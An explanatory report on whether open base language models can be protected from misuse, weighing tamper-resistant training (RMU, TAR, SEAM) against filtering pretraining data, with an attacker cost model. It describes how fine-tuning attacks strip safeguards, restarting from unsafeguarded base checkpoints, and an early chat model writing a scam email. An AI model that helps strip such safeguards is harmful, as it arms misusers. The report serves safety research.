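# Can a base model be protected from misuse before safety training?

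## Base models, safety training and the restart problem

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns from a vast collection of text. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but is a clumsy assistant and has not yet been trained to refuse requests. During post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons. Teaching it to refuse such requests is called safety training. The model that comes out of post-training, with its safeguards in place, is called an aligned model.

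The base model still exists as a file after post-training, and anyone who has that file can repeat post-training without the safety training. The refusals that the developer added are absent from this file because they were trained into a separate copy of the model. This raises the questions of whether a developer can protect the base model itself and how hard it would be to defeat each kind of protection.

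### From text to assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. Developers first collect and clean their text. In pretraining, they run it through the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Whenever the model predicts wrongly, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

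Post-training takes much less computing than pre-training and much more human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Developers use both techniques to teach helpfulness and refusal, so someone who knows how to use them can teach helpfulness without refusal by choosing different examples.

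A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Developers keep many of them, and the base model is the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. Later training doesn't change earlier copies. If a developer saves a checkpoint in May and trains the model to refuse harmful requests in June, the May copy still won't have learned those refusals.

### Knowledge comes first, refusal later

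Most of the evidence suggests that the restart problem is not a small one, because dangerous capabilities come mainly from pretraining rather than post-training. In a survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers then find it hard to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026) go further in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, arguing that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only draws them out in a form people can use.

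Further training seems to leave those capabilities largely intact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of what the model can already do. The ability looks changed or gone, but a modest amount of relevant training brings it back.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same division inside the models. It compared base and post-trained versions of small open models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model classified pairs of statements as true or false. The statements in a pair differed only in their subject, such as one that Paris is in France and one that Seattle is in France. The researchers then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from the true case into the false one to find which pieces changed its answer,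 and so where it stores the fact. For Llama, the resulting maps of the base and fully post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

Du and colleagues also extracted a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with declining harmful requests. It differed between base and post-trained models, whereas a comparable pattern for telling truth from falsehood was nearly the same in both. So post-training leaves factual knowledge in place, but refusal is largely new. Post-training did also produce some new representations of knowledge alongside the old ones. The experiment used small models and simple facts (cities, number comparisons, word translations), so it provides little evidence about harder skills.

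The gap in capability between base models and post-trained models has become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. The claim that post-training only draws out what is already in the base model is therefore more accurate for knowledge than for the ability to carry out a long piece of work. For example, a base model has learned textbook chemistry but may not be able to sustain the work of planning a project with it.

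### Llama 2 and the restart argument

Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, shows the problem most plainly. It was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the weights, run them and change them. Meta published both the base model, called Llama 2, and Llama 2-Chat, the same model after post-training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes both, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

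Someone who wanted an assistant without safeguards could therefore start from either model. They could strip the chat model, which means removing its safeguards by changing its weights or internal activity. Or they could restart from the base model, which means training it into a usable assistant and leaving out the safety training. Even if Meta had made Llama 2-Chat's refusals much harder to remove, this would not have hindered anyone who restarted, because the base model was public too.

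That file was easy to get. Meta asks people who want the base checkpoint to share contact information and accept a licence, which covers code for fine-tuning as well as the trained weights. Meta's terms forbid unlawful uses but cannot prevent them.

The two phases also differed greatly in size. Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining, and the 70-billion-parameter version alone took about 1.7 million hours of processor time. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 examples, having found that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. It then gathered about 1.4 million human judgments of which of two answers was better. Open release saves other companies the cost of pretraining, which Touvron and colleagues count as a benefit, but it also saves that cost for people with bad intentions.

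Meta knew that the base model had no safeguards. It chose not to filter the pretraining text further, reasoning that an unfiltered model would be useful for more tasks, including hate-speech detection, and would need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour afterwards. The paper therefore advises developers to deploy the base model "only after significant safety tuning". It reports that on ToxiGen, a test of hateful statements about social groups, 24.60 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01 per cent for the tuned chat version. But only developers who want a safe product are likely to follow this advice, so it does not prevent deliberate misuse.

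Safety training does not appear to be so entangled with the rest of post-training that leaving it out makes the assistant less helpful. Touvron and colleagues trained six variants from the pretrained model, holding the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 samples and raising the share of safety data from none to all of roughly 100,000 samples. Scores for handling risky prompts rose steeply with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta rightly presented this as good news, since safety training had not reduced helpfulness. But the variant trained without safety data was just as helpful, so the results give no reason to expect that someone who restarts from the base model and skips the refusals will get a worse assistant. The scores are a proxy, since they came from Meta's own automated graders, and they date from a time when chat assistants did much less than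 they do now.

The same paper includes an example of a model becoming useful before it reliably refused harmful requests. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the chat model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote one. The final version declined.

Meta also trained a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, but held back both the base and chat models because it lacked time to red-team them sufficiently, that is, to have testers attack them in search of unsafe behaviour. That reason is sensible for the chat model but puzzling for the base model, because red-teaming a chat model and fixing what the testers find does not change the base checkpoint. It would make sense if the testers were measuring the worst that anyone could get out of the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from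 the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, now recommends that developers judge an open-weight model in this way, by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning.

A restart is not always necessary. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that people can misuse base models without further training.

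### What "protected" can mean

People who disagree about whether a base model can be protected are often using the word differently. It has at least three meanings.

A developer who calls a base model protected may mean that outsiders cannot obtain the checkpoint. This protection depends on locks, staff access and release decisions, not on the model itself. Even a very dangerous model is protected in this sense as long as the developer keeps the file secure.

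Protection could also mean that the model keeps refusing whatever anyone does to it. A base model fresh from pretraining can't meet this standard because it has no trained refusals to keep. Researchers have proposed tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make safeguards survive changes to the weights. But Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

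The remaining option is to ensure that obtaining the model's dangerous abilities takes a lot of computing, data and skill. A developer can do this to varying degrees, even for a checkpoint that everybody has. The main proposal of this kind is to leave dangerous text out of the pretraining data. This is appealing because, as Tse and colleagues write, "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated", though somebody may still be able to teach it to the model from new material.

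A base model can be protected in one sense but not in another, so asking only whether it is "safe" obscures which protection it has. A company may guard an ordinary base model well but have no defence left once somebody copies it. A university may publish a base model that contains no useful information about pathogens. Anyone can use that model, but the dangerous ability is still hard to obtain.

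How the checkpoint got out also matters. When a developer publishes one, everyone gets access at once, but the developer has had the chance beforehand to filter the data, test the worst case, or release only the aligned model. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't undo the release, because nobody can recall the copies.

A stolen checkpoint starts with one holder or a few. The thief may keep it secret, sell it or post it publicly, and it becomes equivalent to a published checkpoint only if it is posted. It may lack any precautions designed for release, because the developer may never have intended to release it. Closed models also depend heavily on defences outside the weights, such as input and output filters and account monitoring, which are not part of the stolen file. The file retains only the measures built into the weights, which for a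 base model are whatever the developer did before post-training.

### What the attacker pays

Because protection in the sense of expense is a matter of degree, it helps to write the expense down. Consider an attacker who wants a particular harmful ability from a model. Four prices matter:

- S is the cost of stripping the aligned model.
- B is the cost of restarting from the base model.
- R is the cost of restoring knowledge that the model lacks.
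- O is the cost of reaching the same ability by other means.

The attacker will take the cheapest route, so

**cost to the attacker = min(R + min(S, B), O)**

where "min" stands for the smaller of the two amounts in the brackets. In words: choose the cheaper starting point, add the price of any missing knowledge, and compare the total with the price of doing without this model altogether.

R covers only knowledge that is absent from both checkpoints, as when the developer removed it from the pretraining data. If the developer trained the knowledge out of only the aligned model, recovering it is part of S, and an attacker who restarts from the base model doesn't need to recover it. O includes using another model, ordinary search engines, textbooks or hired experts. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a proposal for making released models resist malicious fine-tuning, acknowledges that protecting a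 released model would matter less against an attacker with much greater resources, who could train or repurpose a different one.

If an attacker has no way to obtain a checkpoint, the route that starts from it has infinite cost. If the attacker could steal the file, the cost is that of the theft plus the training that follows.

The figures in the table are invented, in dollars, and serve only to show how the parts interact.

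| Situation | S | B | R | O | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints public | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Both public, aligned model hardened | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Base withheld | 10,000 | infinite | 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Base withheld, aligned model hardened | 1,000,000 | infinite | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Both public, knowledge missing | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
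| Both public, cheap alternative exists | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The first two rows describe the Llama 2 situation. Raising the cost of stripping safety training a hundredfold doesn't change the attacker's cost, because the attacker uses the released base model instead. Withholding the base while S stays at 10,000 dollars raises the attacker's cost from 500 to 10,000. Hardening then helps, but only until S reaches 20,000, when the attacker switches to an alternative. If a thief could get the withheld base for 6,000 dollars, B and the attacker's cost would both be 6,500, however much the developer had spent on hardening.

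The attacker has to pay to supply missing knowledge on either route. If the base model is public, an R of 2,000 dollars brings the total to 2,500. The last row shows that no measure can raise the attacker's cost above the price of getting the same ability elsewhere. If that price is 300 dollars, the attacker pays 300, whatever precautions the developer takes. This is the idea behind marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do.

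S and B are comparable only if they buy equally capable models, and ignoring this usually makes the restart look better than it is. Successful stripping leaves the attacker with something close to the developer's finished product. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for attacks on model safeguards, counts tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. A 500-dollar restart may produce a much weaker assistant than 10,000 dollars of stripping, in which case the two prices can't be compared directly.

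Matching the developer's own post-training can be expensive. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post from the month the model was released, puts Meta's spending on human preference data at about $25 million in one place and, after a correction, at $8 million or more in another. Even the lower figure is far more than a hobbyist could afford. To match today's models, an attacker would also have to reproduce the training in reasoning and tool use that has produced much of the recent progress.

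However, someone restarting from a base model can train it on the outputs of a stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this method, called distillation, and cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Some misuse also requires only some of the finished model's abilities, so a fair comparison would specify the ability the attacker needs and then estimate the effort each route to it takes. B is probably low for a task that mostly draws on stored knowledge, but it could well exceed S for long autonomous work, in which case withholding the base model would gain the developer little.

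The prices also depend on who is paying. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. For the same checkpoint, S may be a few hundred dollars for a professional team and out of reach for an ordinary user. But once a professional team posts an unsafe version, the ordinary user needs neither skill nor training equipment, and O for that user falls to the price of a download.

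## The case for hardening the released model and keeping the base back

A developer may want to let people download its model without helping anyone build a weapon. It could publish only the aligned model, keep the base model on its own servers, and train the aligned model's safeguards to survive changes to the weights. An attacker would then have no base model to start from and would find it hard to remove the published model's safeguards. If both protections worked perfectly, the attacker would do better to look elsewhere, and the release would not add to the harm people can already do. The public would still get an assistant they could run privately and adapt to their own work.

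The plan needs better safeguards than ordinary refusal training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Developers may also have a legal reason to do better. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may breach it if malicious users can easily use their models to cause critical harm.

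### Scrambling how the model processes dangerous material

One approach is unlearning, training a model to lose knowledge it already has. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a test of hazardous knowledge. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. RMU corrupts this representation when the text is about a dangerous subject.

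The developer needs two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget (the target domain) and one on everything else (the retained domain). Training then lowers this quantity:

**‖h(target text) − noise‖² + α × ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²**

Here h is the representation in the model being trained, h₀ is the one in the original model, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part pulls the representation of dangerous text towards a random list of numbers. The second keeps the representation of other text close to the original. When someone asks about a dangerous pathogen, the later layers receive noise, with little information they can use to produce an answer.

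A model doesn't store dangerous and harmless biology in separate places, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises existing methods of this kind for altering representations indiscriminately, even though the knowledge to be removed overlaps with knowledge worth keeping.

Circuit breaking is a similar method that targets harmful answers in general as well as particular subjects. Its main technique, representation rerouting, trains the model until its representation of harmful material points in a direction unrelated to the original one. The usual measure is the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) examined a small Llama model part-way through a harmful answer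 and found that the training had changed its representations as intended. The representations also often became much larger, although nothing in the training directly controlled their size.

Both methods shape the model as released, but their objectives don't account for what happens if someone trains it further.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues designed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to fill that gap. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, this safeguard was a method related to RMU that maps dangerous text to random representations. TAR then trains the model in two nested loops.

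In the inner loop, the program plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on dangerous text for 64 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. In the outer loop, the program plays the defender. It measures how dangerous the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer. For the knowledge experiments, it repeated this 750 times. In symbols, with θ for the weights, the defender minimises

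**λ₁ × average of D(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × K(θ)**

D measures the danger left in the attacked copy, averaged over several kinds of simulated attack, and K measures how far the unattacked model's ordinary abilities have drifted. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1. Tracing exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a whole attack would take too much computing, so they approximate it by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

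The choice of D mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues reversed the attacker's goal, aiming to make the attacked copy as bad as possible at predicting dangerous text, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about what comes next worked better, and eventually thwarted the simulated attacker through all 64 steps.

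In the reported results, TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks much better than RMU. The WMDP test consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions cover the expert knowledge around weapons, not weapons themselves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, scored 70.5 per cent on the biosecurity part. RMU cut this to 31.2, but 28 different fine-tuning attacks raised it again, to an average of 57.7. With TAR, the score was 24.0 before the attacks and averaged 31.3 after them. Most of the attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, while TAR's training had simulated only 64.

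Tamirisa and colleagues reported several weaknesses. Two of the 28 attacks, which used a cheaper form of fine-tuning, succeeded. Accuracy on a broad exam of other subjects fell from 67.3 to 54.9 per cent. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. They did not try to stop attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, since such attackers could train a model without safeguards anyway.

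### Making misuse ruin the model

Self-degrading defences are designed to make a model useless if an attacker trains it on harmful data. The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which aimed to make model weights as harmless as possible even when an attacker has them. It tested an early method on a modest task, making it harder to fine-tune a language model to extract demographic information.

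Wang and colleagues built a more ambitious version called SEAM. It relies on gradients. A gradient tells the training program which way to move the weights, and training on harmful examples produces one gradient while training on ordinary examples produces another. SEAM forces the two to point in opposite directions, so that each step towards harmful answers is also a step away from general competence. The full objective has three terms:

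**U + α × P + β × cos(g-harmful, g-ordinary)**

Lowering the cosine term pushes the two gradients apart, so each step an attacker takes damages the model. U makes the model worse at producing harmful answers to begin with, so the attacker has to take more steps. P trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the rest of the process stable. When Wang and colleagues left P out, general performance fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack.

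On Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. The defended model also learned harmless tasks about as well as the original, which matters if the public is to keep adapting it. Wang and colleagues then attacked both models with categories of harm that were not in SEAM's training data. A mild attack raised the SEAM model's harmfulness score to 11.7 per cent and the undefended model's to 27.1 per cent. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's score to 77.5 per cent and left its abilities nearly intact. After the same attack, the SEAM model scored zero for harmfulness but only 26.6 per cent on the general tests, too low to be of use to anybody.

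The researchers tried several attacks adapted to the defence. They leave to future work attacks that try to teach the model a specific harmful task while preserving its general abilities, which is what a serious attacker would want. They also have not tested very large models.

### What happened when other people attacked

Defenders choose which attacks to report, so results from outsiders carry more weight. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model five times each, using the original code and varying only the randomness in training. In the original experiments, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biosecurity score to about 45 per cent. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's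 score. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a defence that fails one time in five offers little security. With slightly different training settings, the attack succeeded consistently. RepNoise, a defence that turns harmful representations into noise, failed in much the same way.

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had damaged the model far more than the original tests suggested. Its score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 54.7 to 21.1 per cent on a programming test. It often responded to harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with gibberish. On one test, the share of other harmful requests it answered rose from 4.3 to 18.8 per cent, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of the old refusals.

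Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under eleven kinds of attack. They found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning. The table gives their results for the methods described above. The last column gives results from a conversation test, which detects loss of fluency that multiple-choice questions miss.

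| Model | Biosecurity score before attack (%) | After the strongest tampering (%) | Conversation before attack (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting is the best of these methods until someone changes the weights, after which it gives almost no protection. The TAR model scores 1.2 for conversation, meaning it can barely hold one, so it looks much stronger in the third column because there was not much left for an attacker to recover. Che and colleagues report that their TAR models often struggled with basic fluency.

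*TamperBench* is the broadest comparison, covering 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The paper measured harm with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 on which only compliant, specific and convincing answers score high, so a broken model is less likely to be mistaken for a dangerous one.

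All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the model's worst-case score by 0.12, but it also lowered its general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, even before any attack. Of that drop, 8 percentage points came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

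*TamperBench* applied seven defences to three different models. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Size didn't help much, since a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached a harm score of 0.93 in a preliminary test. Starting from a base model made no consistent difference. Qwen's base models ended up somewhat more harmful than their post-trained versions, and Llama's ended up slightly less harmful.

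Attackers can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences and argue that all of them assume a limited attack, for example by simulating only a short one or expecting only a small change in the weights. The defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then decides how much training to do. To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models and kept up the same attack for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest training setting, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one.

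The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was considerably less capable from the outset (0.425 against 0.664). Two of the six defences were self-degrading, meaning they were designed to ruin the model if it was attacked, but they did not reliably do so. With one of them, CTRAP, harmfulness on Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting and did not include TAR. None of these four groups tested SEAM, so its much better figures still come only from its inventors' own experiments.

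Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of harmful training. Casper and colleagues, who include Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of TAR, write that the best result in outside tests is only around several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear whether collecting the harmful training data would add a serious obstacle.

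There is also a theoretical reason for caution about unlearning, which is that a model with no information about a subject can still learn it quickly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can behave identically and contain the same information, yet respond to further training at very different speeds. They construct a simple model with no information about the target that recovers in one step. Other such models may recover slowly, but a developer can't guarantee this by measuring what the released model knows.

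Some safeguards fail without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found this in three small open-weight models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard.

### Whether a higher price is still worth paying for

People who favour hardening can accept most of this and reply that security rarely means stopping everybody. Qi and colleagues themselves compare the problem to the rating of safes. A common grade certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find this useful because they learn what the safe is for. Similarly, a safeguard that a specialist can defeat in an afternoon might still stop a curious teenager, or keep a company from accidentally weakening its model's refusals while adapting it to customer service.

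*TamperBench* offers some support for this. It repeated part of the experiment with a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned two of the defences against it. One of them, Booster, trains the model so that a harmful training step gains the attacker less. It cut harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, harm was 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences. So hardening can protect against carelessness and weak attacks, at least on some models.

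The argument about casual misuse is weaker than it looks, however, because casual users can download a copy whose safeguards somebody else has removed. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Hardening deters casual users only until such a copy of the hardened model appears, which is unlikely to take long for a popular model if removing the safeguards takes a few hundred training steps. The argument about accidental weakening is more persuasive, because a company that weakens its own safeguards by mistake isn't looking for a copy without them.

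Defences can also reduce a model's general ability. If a defence lowers a model's score from 0.45 to 0.18, few people will use the model, and those who want a good assistant will choose a less protected rival. RMU and representation rerouting avoid most of this loss but fail quickly under tampering. In the independent tests, defences that strongly resisted tampering usually damaged the model badly. Developers could reasonably add one of the less damaging defences as a precaution against accidents, but the evidence doesn't justify publishing a dangerous model because it has such a defence.

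### What a perfect method would protect

Suppose someone overcomes all these problems and finds a method with no cost in ability that no attack can ever defeat. In the cost formula given earlier, min(R + min(S, B), O), the price of stripping, S, becomes infinite. The attacker's cost is then

**min(R + B, O)**

The method changed only the released model's weights, and the attacker can use the base model instead. The protection it adds therefore depends on B, the effort needed to restart from the base model, and no longer on S.

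Hardening the released model and withholding the base depend on each other, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose stripping the released model's safety training costs 50 dollars, restarting from the base costs 500, the best alternative costs 20,000, and no knowledge is missing. Perfect hardening alone raises the attacker's cost from 50 to 500 dollars. Withholding the base alone leaves it at 50, because the attacker can strip the released model instead. Doing both raises it to 20,000. If stripping is as cheap as the independent tests suggest, withholding the base may gain little for now.

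The developer has to keep every unhardened checkpoint secret, not just the base model. TAR starts from a model that has an ordinary safeguard, and developers usually apply such methods near the end of post-training. Just before that point, the developer has a finished assistant whose refusals are easy to remove. A thief would prefer this copy to the base, since it already follows instructions and uses tools. B should therefore stand for the easiest route from any unhardened checkpoint, including the effort of stealing it. The published experiments give a simple example of the problem, since anyone who wants the biology knowledge that TAR suppressed in Llama-3-8B-Instruct can download Meta's original model.

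A developer can hold back all of these copies, but then its security protects them, not the hardening. To protect a base model that has leaked, the developer would have had to change what the model learned in pretraining.

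## The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base

A developer can also protect a base model by controlling its pretraining data. If the data contains nothing useful about making a pathogen more dangerous, the model is unlikely to learn how. Someone who restarts from that base model and skips the safety training will get an assistant that never refuses, but its answers on this subject will be poor. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that hasn't learned how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it answers every question.

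Leaving dangerous text out of the training data is called data filtering. It raises R, the cost of restoring missing knowledge, in the cost formula min(R + min(S, B), O), so it still gives some protection after a developer publishes the base model or a thief copies it. How much protection depends on how much of the dangerous text the filter removes and how hard it is to teach the model the missing subject afterwards.

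### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of this idea. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models. They wanted a model that contained little of the biology covered by WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier, so they built a filter that combines a keyword list with a classifier.

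A language model built the keyword list by extracting technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers in WMDP's collection on hazardous biology and checking whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 entries, and the program flags any document that contains at least two of them. Searching for words takes little compute, and about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. The list is crude, since it includes general terms such as "bioinformatics" as well as the names of obscure viruses. On labelled test documents, the program caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

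The classifier is a small language model that reviews flagged documents and can clear harmless ones, such as a leaflet that mentions pathogens but only tells people to cover their coughs. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in a lecture or a news story, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams.

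Building the filter and running both steps on all the text took 0.83 per cent as many arithmetic operations as training one model. But the filtering run took nearly a fifth as much processor time as a training run. It occupied 80 high-end processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 for training. A developer only has to filter a collection once, however, and can then train many models on it.

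The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture with more science and more worked questions and answers. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the final mixture. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way but kept flagged documents in the final mixture if the classifier cleared them, so it removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents there. The models had the same design and training settings, and a little text was repeated for the filtered ones to bring them to the same total.

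### What the filtered models didn't know

A model can beat chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while random guessing scores 25. They therefore used two harder versions. For the first, they removed every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they showed the model each answer separately, measured the probability it gave each one, and counted the most probable as its choice.

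The table gives the results as percentages. The broad exam is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and the general average combines it with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Broad exam | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong (keyword list only) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
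| Weak (classifier added for the final mixture) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, all the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they scored nine or ten points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage on that version. The rest may come partly from skill at multiple-choice tests and partly from knowledge that the filter missed.

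Filtering barely changed general ability. The strong filter lowered the score on the broad exam by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it at all. The small gains in the general average come mostly from one reading test and may be due to chance. The team was surprised that ability held up, because the filters had removed a good deal of harmless text. They concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

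A filtered model might also score badly because it has seen fewer exam questions. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both gained about two points on hazardous biology, so the gap remained, and missing knowledge is the better explanation for it.

The unfiltered model scored only 52.8 per cent on the full set of biology questions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 72.4. The team had stopped training once the model passed 50 per cent, to save money for the filtering experiments. The knowledge that filtering suppressed was therefore fairly shallow, and the experiment doesn't establish that filtering would work as well on a model that would otherwise have learned much more.

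### How much knowledge came back

The most important test for a leaked or published base model is whether someone can teach it the knowledge left out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same WMDP collection of biology papers that experts had used to write the exam questions. They went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The test was demanding because a real attacker would rarely have papers so well matched to the exam. It was also longer than any of the ten comparable attacks by other groups that the paper lists.

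The models regained some of the knowledge, but not all of it. The paper plots the scores as curves without printing final percentages, so readers have to rely on written descriptions, which differ. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues write that every model improved on the biology test and that the filtered ones were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline. In a forum post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien puts them "well below" it. In the announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, who led the attacks, says the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training. That is too strong, because the scores rose. A later review by Casper and colleagues understates the result. It credits filtering with making models resist "few-shot learning" of harmful behaviour, which means learning from a handful of examples,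 but the test used tens of thousands.

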